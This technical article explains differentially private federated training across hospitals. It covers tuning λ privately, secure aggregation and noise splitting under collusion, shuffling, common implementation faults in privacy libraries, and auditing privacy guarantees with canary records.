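The main objection to MR-MTL, which Liu and colleagues raise themselves, is that the best λ depends on the patients, so a hospital that searches for it uses their records. The published comparisons don't account for this use of the records. The researchers tried 60 combinations for MR-MTL (ten values of λ with six step sizes each), but only six step sizes for training alone and for joint training.

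Under zero-concentrated accounting with δ = 10⁻⁶, 60 runs at ε = 1 each have a total ε of 8.7, and six such runs have a total of 2.5.

If a hospital does a fixed number of runs $h$ and releases only the best result, the privacy loss can still reach $h\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the loss from one run. Suppose that a run on dataset $X$ is $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to score badly as a run on the adjacent dataset $X'$. The best of $h$ runs scores badly only if they all do, and that is $e^{h\varepsilon}$ times as likely on $X$. In that case, releasing the best result reveals as much as releasing the results of all $h$ runs.

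The remedy is to draw the number of trials at random and keep it secret. A bad result may then just mean that the hospital ran only one or two trials. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, analyze several ways of drawing the number. If each trial satisfies ε-differential privacy (δ = 0), the total privacy loss is at most 3ε with a geometric distribution, as Liu and Talwar had proved in 2019, and at most 2ε with a logarithmic distribution. These totals don't depend on the average number of trials.

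For Gaussian noise the increase is often smaller. In the earlier example of a training run with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Papernot and Steinke's formula gives a total ε of about 1.6 for releasing the best trial when the number of trials is random and averages ten, compared with 3.3 for exactly ten trials. To keep the total ε at 1 with the random number of trials, the hospital must add noise with 2.4 times the variance in every trial.

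That removes most of the benefit in the ten-hospital example. Suppose both variances are 1 and $v$ is all privacy noise. Tuning raises $v$ to 2.4, so even the best λ gives a squared error of 0.88, compared with 0.55 if λ were known and 1 for either simple option. If tuning doubles ε, as in the case with δ = 0, the hospital has to halve the ε of each trial. Then $v$ is 4 and the error is 1.12, which is worse than not tuning.

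The search may also miss the best λ. With the logarithmic distribution and an average of ten trials, the hospital tries only one value 27% of the time. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in simulations that tried ten values of λ on average. Tuning greatly reduced the advantage in some settings and more than canceled it in others.

The lower privacy loss applies only if the other trials stay secret, which is harder to ensure in federated training. If the network repeats the whole training for every λ, the server sees messages from every run, and each hospital must count them all against its privacy budget. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hospitals exchange messages for just one run, with a public λ. Each hospital tries other values locally, pulling its models towards the average from that run, and releases only the best model at the end. Its privacy budget must cover both the messages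 and the released model. A hospital that keeps its model in-house can try as many values as it likes under ISRL-DP, because these trials don't affect anything it sends.

### How much tuning really reveals

Even a single setting can expose the records used to tune it. Papernot and Steinke constructed an example with 40 data points and a classifier that has one setting to tune. Adding eight outliers clearly changed the best value of that setting, so anyone who knew the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were in the data. The example involves eight records rather than one, and Papernot and Steinke designed it to leak, but it shows that adding noise only during training doesn't protect the records used for tuning.

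Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, found that the general formula for the privacy loss from tuning is tight, meaning that for some algorithms tuning reveals as much as the formula allows. But for noisy gradient descent, their simulated attacks found hardly any extra leakage under the most realistic assumptions, and even their strongest attacker fell well short of the theoretical limit. Failed attacks can't justify a smaller ε, but Xiang and colleagues also proved tighter bounds for noisy gradient descent, which a hospital can use.

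*Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which tuning trials can have different privacy budgets. The total privacy loss is roughly twice the selected trial's budget, even if the search also ran trials with larger budgets. If a hospital selects a trial with ε = 0.5, the total is about 1. This suits a hospital that needs a certain accuracy and wants to reach it with as little privacy loss as possible. But a promise made to patients beforehand must cover roughly twice the largest budget the hospital might select.

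*Differentially Private Preconditioned Power Iteration Method for Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses Papernot and Steinke's approach to choose the settings of a private method for summarizing data with many variables.

### Setting λ without a private search

Fixing λ before looking at the records uses none of the privacy budget. Judging by the formula for $E(\lambda)$, a rough guess is often good enough. When both variances are 1, a λ that is too large or too small by a factor of two raises the squared error from 0.55 to 0.60. A factor of four raises it to 0.71, which is still below the 0.88 for private tuning in the example above.

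When privacy noise dominates, it is safer to set λ too high than too low. With $v = 4$, the best λ is 4. Setting λ to 16 gives an error of 1.21, but setting it to 1 gives 1.53, which is worse than the 1.30 of a single shared model.

A hospital knows how much noise it adds, so the hard part is estimating how much the hospitals differ. In the one-number model, the server could do this from the published rates, and such post-processing causes no further privacy loss. The rates have variance $\tau^2 + v$, so the server can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting $v$ from their observed variance. The estimate would be rough, since with ten hospitals its standard error is nearly 50% even if the rates are exact, but the error curve is flat enough that a rough estimate is adequate.

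Liu and colleagues explain why this is hard to apply in real training. Researchers have used the variation between updates to measure how much silos differ, but this variation can change during training even though the patients stay the same. Adjusting λ automatically with little privacy loss was an open problem when they wrote.

Using public data is a more practical way to choose λ. Hospitals that do a trial run of training on public silos to estimate the loss of accuracy, as described earlier, can compare several values of λ at the same time without using any privacy budget. The best value carries over only if the public silos differ from one another about as much as the hospitals do.

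If no suitable public data exist, a hospital can tune on a small random part of its own records. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) do this in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, then extrapolate the best settings to the full dataset. In their experiments, this consistently gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's method and needed less computation. The extrapolation is important for λ because, with a tenth of the records and the same ε, the sampling variance is ten times larger and the variance of the privacy noise is a hundred times larger. The best λ for the small sample would therefore be far too high for the full dataset.

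Whichever method a hospital uses, it should say whether its stated ε includes tuning. If the total is prohibitively high, Papernot and Steinke suggest giving one ε for the final training run alone and another for the whole procedure, which is the figure that patients' protection depends on.

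## Reducing the noise with secure aggregation or shuffling

Under ISRL-DP, every hospital adds enough noise to protect its records on its own. When ten hospitals do this, the sum of their messages contains ten times the noise variance that a trusted server would have added. The hospitals need the extra noise only because the server can read each message separately. If the server could see only the sum, or could not tell which hospital sent which message, each hospital could add less noise. But a message with less noise protects the hospital's patients poorly if someone manages to read it separately.

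### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the hospitals' messages. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, found that masking was the most common technique in federated learning. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its message and the other subtracts. Here are three hospitals that keep only the last two digits of every result:

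| Hospital | True value | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +62 (shared with B), +31 (shared with C) | 98 |
| B | 7 | −62 (shared with A), +88 (shared with C) | 33 |
| C | 9 | −31 (shared with A), −88 (shared with B) | 90 |

The messages add up to 221, whose last two digits are 21, the sum of 5, 7 and 9. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the server learns nothing from it.

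A real update needs a mask for every parameter, but the hospitals don't have to exchange the full list of masks. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a short key, which both expand into the same list of random-looking numbers, so ten hospitals need 45 keys. Masks work on whole numbers, so the hospitals round their updates first. They also have to apply any weights themselves, because the server can no longer weight individual messages.

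Secure aggregation alone gives no differential privacy because the masks cancel out in the sum. Without added noise, the server learns the exact sum, so the earlier attack of subtracting everyone else's gradients still works. Nine of ten hospitals can also subtract their own updates from the sum to get the tenth's exact update.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted updates, but it doesn't limit what the sum or the finished model reveals, so it isn't a substitute for differential privacy. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, suggest that institutions may prefer it to differential privacy because it doesn't reduce accuracy. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, tested masking without noise on brain recordings split among 10, 40 and 70 simulated hospitals. They are more careful,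 and don't claim that masking protects against inference from the finished model.

### Splitting the noise among ten hospitals

Let σ² be the noise variance that a hospital needs in its message under ISRL-DP. Replacing one of its records changes the sum of all ten messages by the same amount as it changes that hospital's message, so a variance of σ² is also enough for the sum. The variances of the hospitals' noise add up, so if the server sees only the sum and the hospitals don't try to learn anything from it, each hospital can add noise with variance σ²/10.

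Curious hospitals need more caution, because each knows its own noise and can subtract it. If up to four hospitals may pool what they know, only the noise of the other six protects the patients, so each hospital must add σ²/6. If the other nine may all pool their knowledge, Alice's hospital is on its own and must add the full σ², which is the ISRL-DP amount. In general, with $N$ hospitals of which up to $q$ may collude, each one adds

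$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N-q}.$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if secure aggregation fails and the server reads one hospital's messages throughout training. It uses the earlier target of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ with zero-concentrated accounting.

| Hospitals that may pool knowledge | Each hospital adds | Variance in the sum | Standard deviation relative to a trusted server | ε if the server reads one hospital's messages |
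|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | σ²/10 | σ² | 1 | 3.3 |
| one | σ²/9 | 1.1σ² | 1.05 | 3.1 |
| four | σ²/6 | 1.7σ² | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| nine | σ² | 10σ² | 3.2 | 1 |

Planning for four colluders reduces accuracy only slightly compared with a trusted server, and the noise is still less than half of what ISRL-DP requires. If the protocol fails, an attacker's certainty could rise from 50% to about 92%, compared with 73% at ε = 1, which is a serious but not total loss of privacy. If 1,000 participants each added noise of variance σ²/1,000, the noise would fall much further, but an exposed message would have an ε of almost 50.

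Published formulas differ slightly in how colluders are counted. *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Truex, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) has each party add noise with variance σ²/(t−1), where $t$ is the smallest number of honest parties. With six honest hospitals, each adds σ²/5, a little more than necessary. The method uses encryption instead of masks, and with $t$ = 6 at least five of the ten hospitals must cooperate to decrypt the sum, so four colluders can't decrypt anything.

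*Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data* (Heikkilä, Lagerspetz and colleagues, 2017) uses σ²/(N−T−1). The extra 1 counts the curious hospital itself, so a coalition of four corresponds to $T$ = 3 and again gives σ²/6.

Heikkilä, Koskela and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning*, tested this kind of noise splitting on everyday photographs. Accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a trusted server and clearly better, especially at ε below 2, than when each participant added its full noise. They recommend pairwise keys for up to a few dozen participants. Larger groups can split each message into random shares and send them to several servers, which is safe as long as at least one server doesn't collude with the rest.

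The same work found that drawing one joint batch of fixed size across the network weakens the privacy gain from sampling, because colluding hospitals that know how many of their own records are in the batch can work out how many came from everyone else. It is safer for each hospital to include each of its records independently with a fixed probability.

Hospitals often want to take several local steps before each report, which makes the shared-noise calculation harder. One record can influence every step, so in the usual proof the bound on its effect on the update grows in proportion to the number of steps. Truex and colleagues used shared noise with several local steps, but their proof did not cover that case. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Heikkilä, 2024) showed that, under some assumptions, everyone's noise can count towards the protection of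 each local step, even though the hospitals combine their updates only once per round. With few rounds of communication, counting the noise this way raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points on images of clothing and by about 4 points on photographs and on census income data.

Several servers can avoid the extra noise for colluders by generating the noise jointly under encryption, so that nobody knows it or can subtract it. Capano and colleagues note that this takes more computation and communication, and the servers must not collude. For ten hospitals, it would reduce the standard deviation by only about 23% compared with each hospital adding noise with variance σ²/6, which hardly justifies setting up more servers.

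### When a hospital drops out or adds no noise

When a hospital drops out, its share of the noise is lost. Suppose the network has planned for four colluders, all four collude, and one of the other six hospitals is missing throughout training. Noise from five hospitals instead of six then protects the patients, which raises ε from 1 to about 1.1. A hospital that stays in but adds no noise, perhaps because of a software error, has the same effect. In the 2017 formula, $T$ covers colluders, dropouts and hospitals that add no noise, so a network that expects both collusion and dropouts should count both.

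Missing noise is hard to detect because the masks that hide each update also hide whether it contains noise. Under ISRL-DP, Alice's hospital can check everything her protection depends on, but shared noise makes her protection also depend on software running at other hospitals.

Dropouts also disrupt the masks. If hospital C disappears after the others have added the masks they share with it, those masks no longer cancel and the sum is useless. Rajabi and Toorani describe the standard remedy:

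1. Each hospital splits its masking key into pieces and gives them to other hospitals. A set number of these hospitals can rebuild the key together.
2. If C drops out, the others send the server enough pieces to rebuild C's key and remove the leftover masks.
3. C's message may merely be late, and a server with C's key could then unmask it. Each hospital therefore also adds a private mask of its own and splits the key for that one in the same way.
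4. For each hospital, the others release pieces of only one of the two keys: the private one if its message arrived, the shared one if it didn't.

A dishonest server could tell some hospitals that C had dropped out and others that it hadn't, and so collect both keys. Stricter versions of the protocol prevent this by having the hospitals sign statements about who took part and check them before releasing any pieces. These safeguards slowed training rounds in Rajabi and Toorani's tests.

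The sum can also include too few participants to hide their individual updates. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) describes an earlier scheme in which some patterns of dropouts left only one participant in part of the sum, exposing that part of the participant's update. A network should therefore cancel any round in which too few hospitals remain.

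If participants add enough noise to allow for many dropouts, the total is more than needed when everyone stays. *Dordis* (2022) adds a step that removes the excess once it is clear who has stayed. Huang and colleagues expect institutions to have stable connections and to take part throughout, so hospitals need such methods less than phone networks do.

### Shuffling the messages

The shuffler described earlier puts each round's messages in random order before they reach the server. The hospitals encrypt their messages so that the server can read them but the shuffler can't. Training is (ε, δ)-shuffle differentially private if the whole collection of shuffled messages satisfies the usual inequality whenever one record in any hospital changes.

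To learn about Alice, the server now has to find her hospital's message among the others. Shuffling reduces an ISRL-DP budget of $\varepsilon_0$ to a privacy loss of the order of $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt N$, as in the lower-bound proof by Lowy and Razaviyayn. Each hospital can therefore use a budget about $\sqrt N$ times larger, add correspondingly less noise, and still meet the privacy target once the messages are shuffled. When all hospitals draw their patients from the same population, the excess risk matches the best possible rate for a trusted server, up to logarithmic factors.

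For ten hospitals, $\sqrt N$ is about 3.2, so shuffling can reduce the noise by a factor of about three at best. This equals the saving from secure aggregation without colluders, but constants and logarithmic factors can easily cancel it, so a small network may gain almost nothing. Suppose each of ten hospitals uses randomized response with ε = 1 to report one yes-or-no fact about one patient, and the true answer everywhere is no. About 4% of the time, all ten reports are "no". Shuffling them then changes nothing, so the server learns as much about Alice as if it had read her hospital's report directly. To claim ε = 0.32 for the shuffled reports, the network would have to accept a δ of at least 2%. With 1,000 hospitals, the reports would almost never all be "no".

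Hospitals also differ in ways that shuffling can't hide. An update from a children's hospital may look unlike one from a cancer center, and each may resemble the same hospital's update from the previous round. A server that can identify the senders from their updates can undo the shuffling, which leaves patients with only the weaker guarantee $\varepsilon_0$. More ISRL-DP noise wouldn't reliably prevent this, because it hides single records, not the overall characteristics of a hospital's patients. The conditions of Lowy and Razaviyayn's proof, described earlier, rule this out, but a network of ten hospitals can't realistically meet them. Secure aggregation avoids this weakness because the server never sees the individual updates.

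### Training without a server

If every message has full ISRL-DP noise, the guarantee stays the same when hospitals send their messages directly to each other instead of to a server. Because no hospital sees everything in this setup, some methods try to use less noise.

In one such method, a single copy of the model travels through the network. The hospital that has it takes a few noisy training steps, then passes it to a randomly chosen neighbor. After the model leaves Alice's hospital, several others may add noise before it reaches hospital B. *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much B can learn from the copies it receives. The guarantee is pairwise, so Alice's hospital can have a different privacy loss towards each of the others.

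They use f-differential privacy, which describes an attacker by two error rates. For every rate of false alarms α, a function $f(\alpha)$ gives the lowest rate of misses that any test for Alice's record could achieve. Keeping the whole curve preserves information that a single ε or a Rényi divergence loses. The calculation has three parts:

- **Arrival time.** For each number of steps $t$, they compute the probability that the model first reaches B exactly $t$ steps after leaving Alice's hospital.
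- **Fading.** For convex losses, the noise added along the way gradually hides Alice's influence. In a simple case with one training step per visit, her influence relative to the accumulated noise falls roughly as $1/\sqrt t$. For deep networks, the proof gives no such fading.
- **Repeated visits.** They combine the error curves for the different arrival times, then add up the loss over all of B's visits. The number of visits is random, so the bound has to allow for more than the average. With 1,000 steps among ten fully connected hospitals, it must allow about 180 visits to B instead of the expected 100 to keep the chance of exceeding it below one in a million.

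This accounting gives a smaller ε for the same noise, so a network can reach its target ε with less noise. At ε = 5, replacing the earlier Rényi accounting raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 64.7% to 79.2% in a sparsely connected network, and from 81.3% to 86.9% in a network where every participant could reach every other.

Those gains may not carry over to hospitals. The main analysis protects a participant's whole dataset, though Li, Su and colleagues also derive a version for single records. A pairwise guarantee also assumes that the hospitals don't share the models they see, but ten hospitals that know each other well might. If the hospital that passes the model to Alice's hospital and the one that receives it next compare their versions, only the noise from that one visit protects Alice.

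The same paper analyzes a method that accounts for collusion. Each pair of neighboring hospitals agrees on random noise, which one adds and the other subtracts. Each hospital also adds a smaller amount of independent noise. The shared noise cancels in the network's average, much like the masks in secure aggregation. If the shared noise is very large, each hospital needs independent noise of variance σ²/(N−q), which again gives σ²/6 for ten hospitals with four colluders. But every hospital should share noise with many others, because in a ring, a hospital's two neighbors together know all of its shared noise and can remove it, leaving only the independent noise of variance σ²/6.

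### When the extra complexity is worth it

A network should first check whether privacy noise is its main source of error. In the earlier example of ten hospitals with 10,000 patients each and ε = 1, the estimated excess risk for a model with 100 parameters is about 0.0035. Splitting the noise while allowing for four colluders would reduce this risk only to 0.0033, so the hospitals might as well add the full ISRL-DP noise and skip the cryptography. With a million parameters, splitting the noise would reduce the estimate from 0.035 to 0.016, which could justify considerable effort.

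Splitting the noise among hospitals makes sense if they can also agree on a realistic maximum number of colluding hospitals, inspect each other's software, and handle dropouts. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) lists the practical burdens: managing keys, coordinating the protocol, and deciding whether to continue, wait or restart when a hospital drops out. The network should then publish two values of ε, for example ε = 1 if at most four hospitals collude and ε = 2.5 if the server can read individual messages.

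Hospitals can also use secure aggregation without reducing their noise. This doesn't improve accuracy, but it lowers ε from 1 to about 0.3 against anyone who sees only the sums, and the full ISRL-DP guarantee still holds if the protocol fails. Secure aggregation also hides facts about a whole hospital, such as a high death rate after surgery, from the server. For networks where revealing such facts is a concern, it may be worthwhile even for a small model.

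Shuffling is better suited to thousands of similar participants, such as phones, than to ten dissimilar hospitals. Training without a server is reasonable when there is no acceptable operator to run one, but a small group of hospitals should keep the full ISRL-DP noise in every message. Passing a model from member to member is more likely to reduce the noise needed in a large, sparse network whose members have little contact with each other.

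## Testing whether the guarantee holds in practice

A privacy proof covers an algorithm, but patients depend on the program their hospital runs, and a single misplaced division can make the program differ from the algorithm. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, examined the published code of Backpropagation Clipping, a training method that reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21. That beat the state of the art by a factor of 30, which was a reason for suspicion. They showed that the true ε was above 2.79.

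The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, which divides each image's gradient by 4,096. It then clipped these smaller gradients to the full bound, so one image could still change the total by that bound. But the program set the noise as if it had clipped before dividing, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers acknowledged the error and began correcting it.

A quick check of the gradient's length would have caught this error. If no record can contribute more than $s$ to a batch of $K$ records, the batch's gradient can't be longer than $Ks$, but the faulty program produced longer ones.

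Such errors are common. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 open-source privacy libraries that found 13 violations, although testing stopped at the first bug in each implementation. The test runs a program on one dataset and saves every noisy result. It then reruns the program on an adjacent dataset with the same random numbers and makes each noise step return the saved result. Everything computed from those results should be identical, so any difference means that raw data have bypassed the noise. If the inputs to a noise step differ between the two runs by more than the declared sensitivity, the noise is too small.

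One of the violations was in Diffprivlib, a library whose logistic regression read the list of possible labels from the data. In a hospital, that list could reveal whether anyone in the training set had a rare diagnosis.

### Common faults and how to spot them

Some programs clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient, which makes the noise $K$ times too small. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested a program with this fault and a claimed ε of 1.27, and measured an ε above 35. According to *DataGuard* (2026), some federated systems clip per batch because they aim to hide a whole client, so software sold as differentially private may not protect individual records. To check for this fault, the hospital can switch off the noise, replace one test record with an extreme one, and measure how much the message changes. The program is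 faulty if the change exceeds $2C/K$.

*Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that batch normalization also breaks the limit on each record's influence, even when the program clips every record. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) says that losses computed on pairs of records cause similar trouble. The sign of either problem is that a patient's gradient changes when other patients in the batch change. A hospital that wants to keep batch normalization can also clip and add noise to the batch statistics, but this uses some of the privacy budget.

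Sampling faults are harder to see. The accounting often assumes that each record joins each batch independently with a fixed probability, while the program shuffles the records and cuts the list into equal batches. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) warns that this difference can greatly affect the privacy analysis. It can be detected from the batch sizes. With 10,000 records and a 1% sampling rate, independent sampling produces batch sizes that vary around 100 with a standard deviation of about 10, while shuffling produces batches of exactly 100. A hospital that shuffles can still state a valid ε if it claims no privacy benefit from sampling and counts one full use of every record per pass through the data.

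Software tends to divide the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size, which the standard analysis leaves out. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this step can weaken guarantees for adding or removing a record. Adding or removing a record can change the batch size and therefore the scale of the noise, which an attacker can measure precisely in a model with many parameters. In one of the paper's cases, an attacker who misses half the members wrongly flags fewer than 20% of non-members, although under the standard analysis that rate should exceed 40%.

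They also tested four published implementations on small datasets, and all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. Three of them use Opacus, Meta's library for private training. Cebere and colleagues found a related problem in Opacus but regard it as a violation for small datasets. Wang and colleagues calculate that it can remain substantial for large ones. Hospitals can largely avoid this dispute under ISRL-DP because the number of records is fixed, and dividing by a fixed batch size is post-processing, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

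The noise itself can be defective. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so computed Gaussian noise takes only certain values. Adding it to two different true answers can produce two different sets of possible results, and the last digits of a message may then rule out one dataset completely. The sign of this fault is a result that occurs with one dataset but never with the other, however often the program runs. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions this fault and badly managed random seeds as errors that can arise even when the privacy analysis is correct.

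A seed determines which "random" numbers a program generates. An official example for JAX, Google's numerical computing library, used the same seed for the noise on different sets of parameters. Anyone who knows this can cancel the noise by subtracting one set of noisy values from another. A seed in a configuration file shared by all hospitals would be worse, because each hospital could generate the others' noise and remove it from their messages. Noise should therefore look unrelated across layers, rounds and hospitals, and running the same computation twice should give different messages.

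Missing values cause a cruder leak. Programs often store a missing blood test as "not a number". Every size comparison with that value is false, so clipping can leave it unchanged. The whole message may then become "not a number", which reveals that some patient's record was incomplete. Of the libraries that Cebere and colleagues tested with such inputs, only Google's handled them correctly throughout.

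Finally, a program can add the right noise but report the wrong total privacy loss. Cebere and colleagues found that a synthetic data tool from the company MOSTLY AI could run two noisy steps on the same column, each using the full privacy budget, and report ε when the actual total was 2ε. This error grows when training repeats a noisy step over many rounds. If a hospital uses ε = 1 in each of 100 rounds and reports 1 as the total, the actual ε is about 11.6 for Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁶. If someone changes the number of rounds but not the noise, and the reported ε stays the same, the program has this fault.

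### Auditing with test records

Checks for known faults won't find unknown ones. A privacy audit instead attacks the program and measures how well the attack works:

1. The auditor creates a test record that should stand out, such as a scan with the wrong label. Auditors call it a canary.
2. The auditor trains many models on a dataset that contains the canary, and equally many on one with an ordinary record in its place.
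3. An attacker looks at the output of each run and guesses whether the canary was in the data.

Suppose the attacker detects the canary in 30% of the runs that used it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. By the earlier limit on membership inference, the true positive rate (TPR) is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Therefore

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}} \;\approx\; \ln\frac{0.30}{0.05} = \ln 6 \approx 1.8 ,$$

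since a δ of 10⁻⁵ makes no visible difference.

The measured rates could be partly luck, so the auditor needs confidence intervals. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the attacker was right 300 times and raised 50 false alarms. The usual method, due to Clopper and Pearson, computes the limits directly from the binomial distribution. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each rate, the true positive rate is at least 27.2% and the false positive rate at most 6.5%. The bound becomes

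$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{0.272}{0.065} \approx 1.42$$

with 95% confidence. If the hospital had claimed ε = 1, a false positive rate of 6.5% would allow a true positive rate of at most about 18%, so the audit refutes the claim.

Tramèr and colleagues used this method to test Backpropagation Clipping, training 100,000 models of each kind. They wanted overwhelming evidence, but 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claimed ε of 0.21 with 99% confidence. Training 1,000 models takes about eight hours on one graphics processor.

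An auditor who knows what kind of noise was added can learn more from the same runs. For Gaussian noise, a single number determines the attacker's whole trade-off between false alarms and misses, so the auditor can work out the full curve from any one point on it. The counts in the example would then imply an ε of at least about 3.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵, provided the noise is Gaussian and the canary takes part every time. *Tight Auditing* found that this approach gave a close estimate from 1,000 observations, whereas the simple ratio needed 100 million.

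The attacker needs a threshold, such as a loss below which a record counts as a member. Auditors often try many thresholds and report the one that gives the highest ε, a statistical mistake that favors results that are high by chance. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, recalculated earlier audits and found that the reported bounds exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower.

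The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on separate runs, as Tramèr and colleagues did. An auditor can also fix 20 candidate thresholds beforehand and widen every interval so that all 20 intervals hold simultaneously. If the best threshold gave the counts in the example, the bound would fall from 1.42 to about 1.2, which would still refute ε = 1.

### Reading every message or only the finished model

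The ISRL-DP guarantee applies to everything a hospital sends, so a test has to let the attacker see every message the server receives. An auditor who looks only at the finished model tests central differential privacy, which can hold even if the messages reveal information about individual records.

An attacker in the server's position compares each noisy message with the canary's gradient. The two should point in similar directions slightly more often when the canary is in the data. Each round gives another observation, so even a single training run provides many. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) improved the test of the finished model by choosing starting parameters that make the canary easier to detect. The table shows results on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

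| What the attacker sees | ε from the proof | ε measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| every update | 1 | 0.95 | *Tight Auditing* |
| every update | 8 | 7.1 | *Tight Auditing* |
| finished model | 8 | about 1.6 | *Tight Auditing* |
| finished model, chosen starting parameters | 10 | 5.0 | Annamalai and De Cristofaro |
| the same, trained on 1,000 images | 10 | 7.0 | Annamalai and De Cristofaro |

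When the tester can see every update, the measured ε nearly reaches the theoretical one, so a fault would be hard to miss. Testing only the finished model at a theoretical ε of 8 gives a much lower measured value, and a program with a true ε of 12 might produce much the same result.

In the audits of every update, the auditor had the advantage of inserting an artificial gradient instead of a record. Audits with real input images were also nearly tight for ε below 10 on one type of network, but weaker on another. Auditing the first 250 of 2,500 steps gave a higher estimate than auditing the whole run, so an auditor with limited time should concentrate on the early rounds.

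A hospital can test its own ISRL-DP guarantee without involving the rest of the network. The definition holds the other hospitals' messages fixed, so the hospital can run its program on synthetic records with a prepared series of model parameters. It should record everything the program would send, including validation scores and any other reports, before masking the messages for secure aggregation. The test uses no privacy budget because it involves no patient data.

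In the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 patients, at ε = 1 over 100 rounds, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0107, and replacing one record moved a message by at most 0.0002. If the program is correct, an attacker who combines all 100 messages in the best possible way and accepts 5% false alarms would detect the canary only about 7% of the time. A detection rate of 30% would point to a serious fault.

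### Audits that need only one training run

Training thousands of models is infeasible for large networks, so Steinke and colleagues proposed inserting many canaries into a single run. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) analyzes a version in which the auditor prepares pairs of records and flips a coin for each pair to decide which record to use. After training, the attacker guesses the coin flips and may skip any pair. This pairing fits ISRL-DP, which also compares datasets that differ by the replacement of a record.

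For δ = 0, the attacker's expected share of correct guesses is at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the same limit on certainty as for a single record. If the attacker answers for 200 pairs and gets 160 right, the estimate of ε is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Allowing for luck, ε is at least about 1.09 with 95% confidence, so one run is enough to refute a claim of ε = 1. Steinke and colleagues proved that such bounds are valid even though all the guesses come from the same model.

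A valid lower bound on ε can still be far below the true value. Keinan and colleagues prove this with three programs that provide no differential privacy, so their true ε is infinite.

| What the program publishes | Best share of correct guesses in a one-run audit |
|---|---|
| one randomly chosen record | close to 50% with many guesses |
| all records with a probability of 1%, otherwise nothing | 50.5% |
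| whether the number of ones in a list of zeros and ones is odd or even | 50% |

In the first program, the attacker learns about one record and has to guess the others blindly. The second leaks so rarely that one run will probably miss the leak. The third mixes all the records together, so nobody can work out one without knowing the rest. Differential privacy protects against an attacker who does know the rest, but a one-run audit randomizes many records at once and doesn't reveal the rest to the attacker.

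Keinan and colleagues call this last problem interference and consider it the main obstacle for noisy gradient descent. Interference applies directly to hospitals, whose messages are averages over many records. Adding canaries gives the auditor more guesses but can make each canary harder to detect. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyzes a similar trade-off between bias and variance to determine when one run can be enough. Its method gave higher bounds than the original one-run audit and detected faults in flawed programs.

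*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* reports bounds that match the theoretical ε, including for Gaussian noise with random sampling, where older methods gave very weak bounds. Its audit uses the full trade-off between false alarms and misses, and accounts for the attacker answering only where the evidence is strongest.

This is consistent with the limits that Keinan and colleagues proved. The improved method gets a better bound from the same guesses, but if interference has made those guesses no better than chance, no calculation can recover the lost information. One-run audits are also open to the selection error that Dorseuil and colleagues describe, because auditors often choose the number of guesses after seeing which number gives the highest ε.

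*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and concludes that no existing audit of noisy gradient descent is all three of computationally efficient, tight and able to test the whole program without major modifications. A hospital with a small model on tabular data is better placed than most, since thousands of runs are feasible.

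### What a passed audit leaves open

An audit can prove that ε is too high, but passing one doesn't prove that ε is low enough. The audit's confidence level applies to the measured lower bound on ε, which a better attack or a different canary might raise. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that if an audit finds no violation, users can be assured of the guarantee at some level of confidence. Cebere and colleagues are more careful and say that passing their test shows only that it found no violation for the datasets and program paths it tried.

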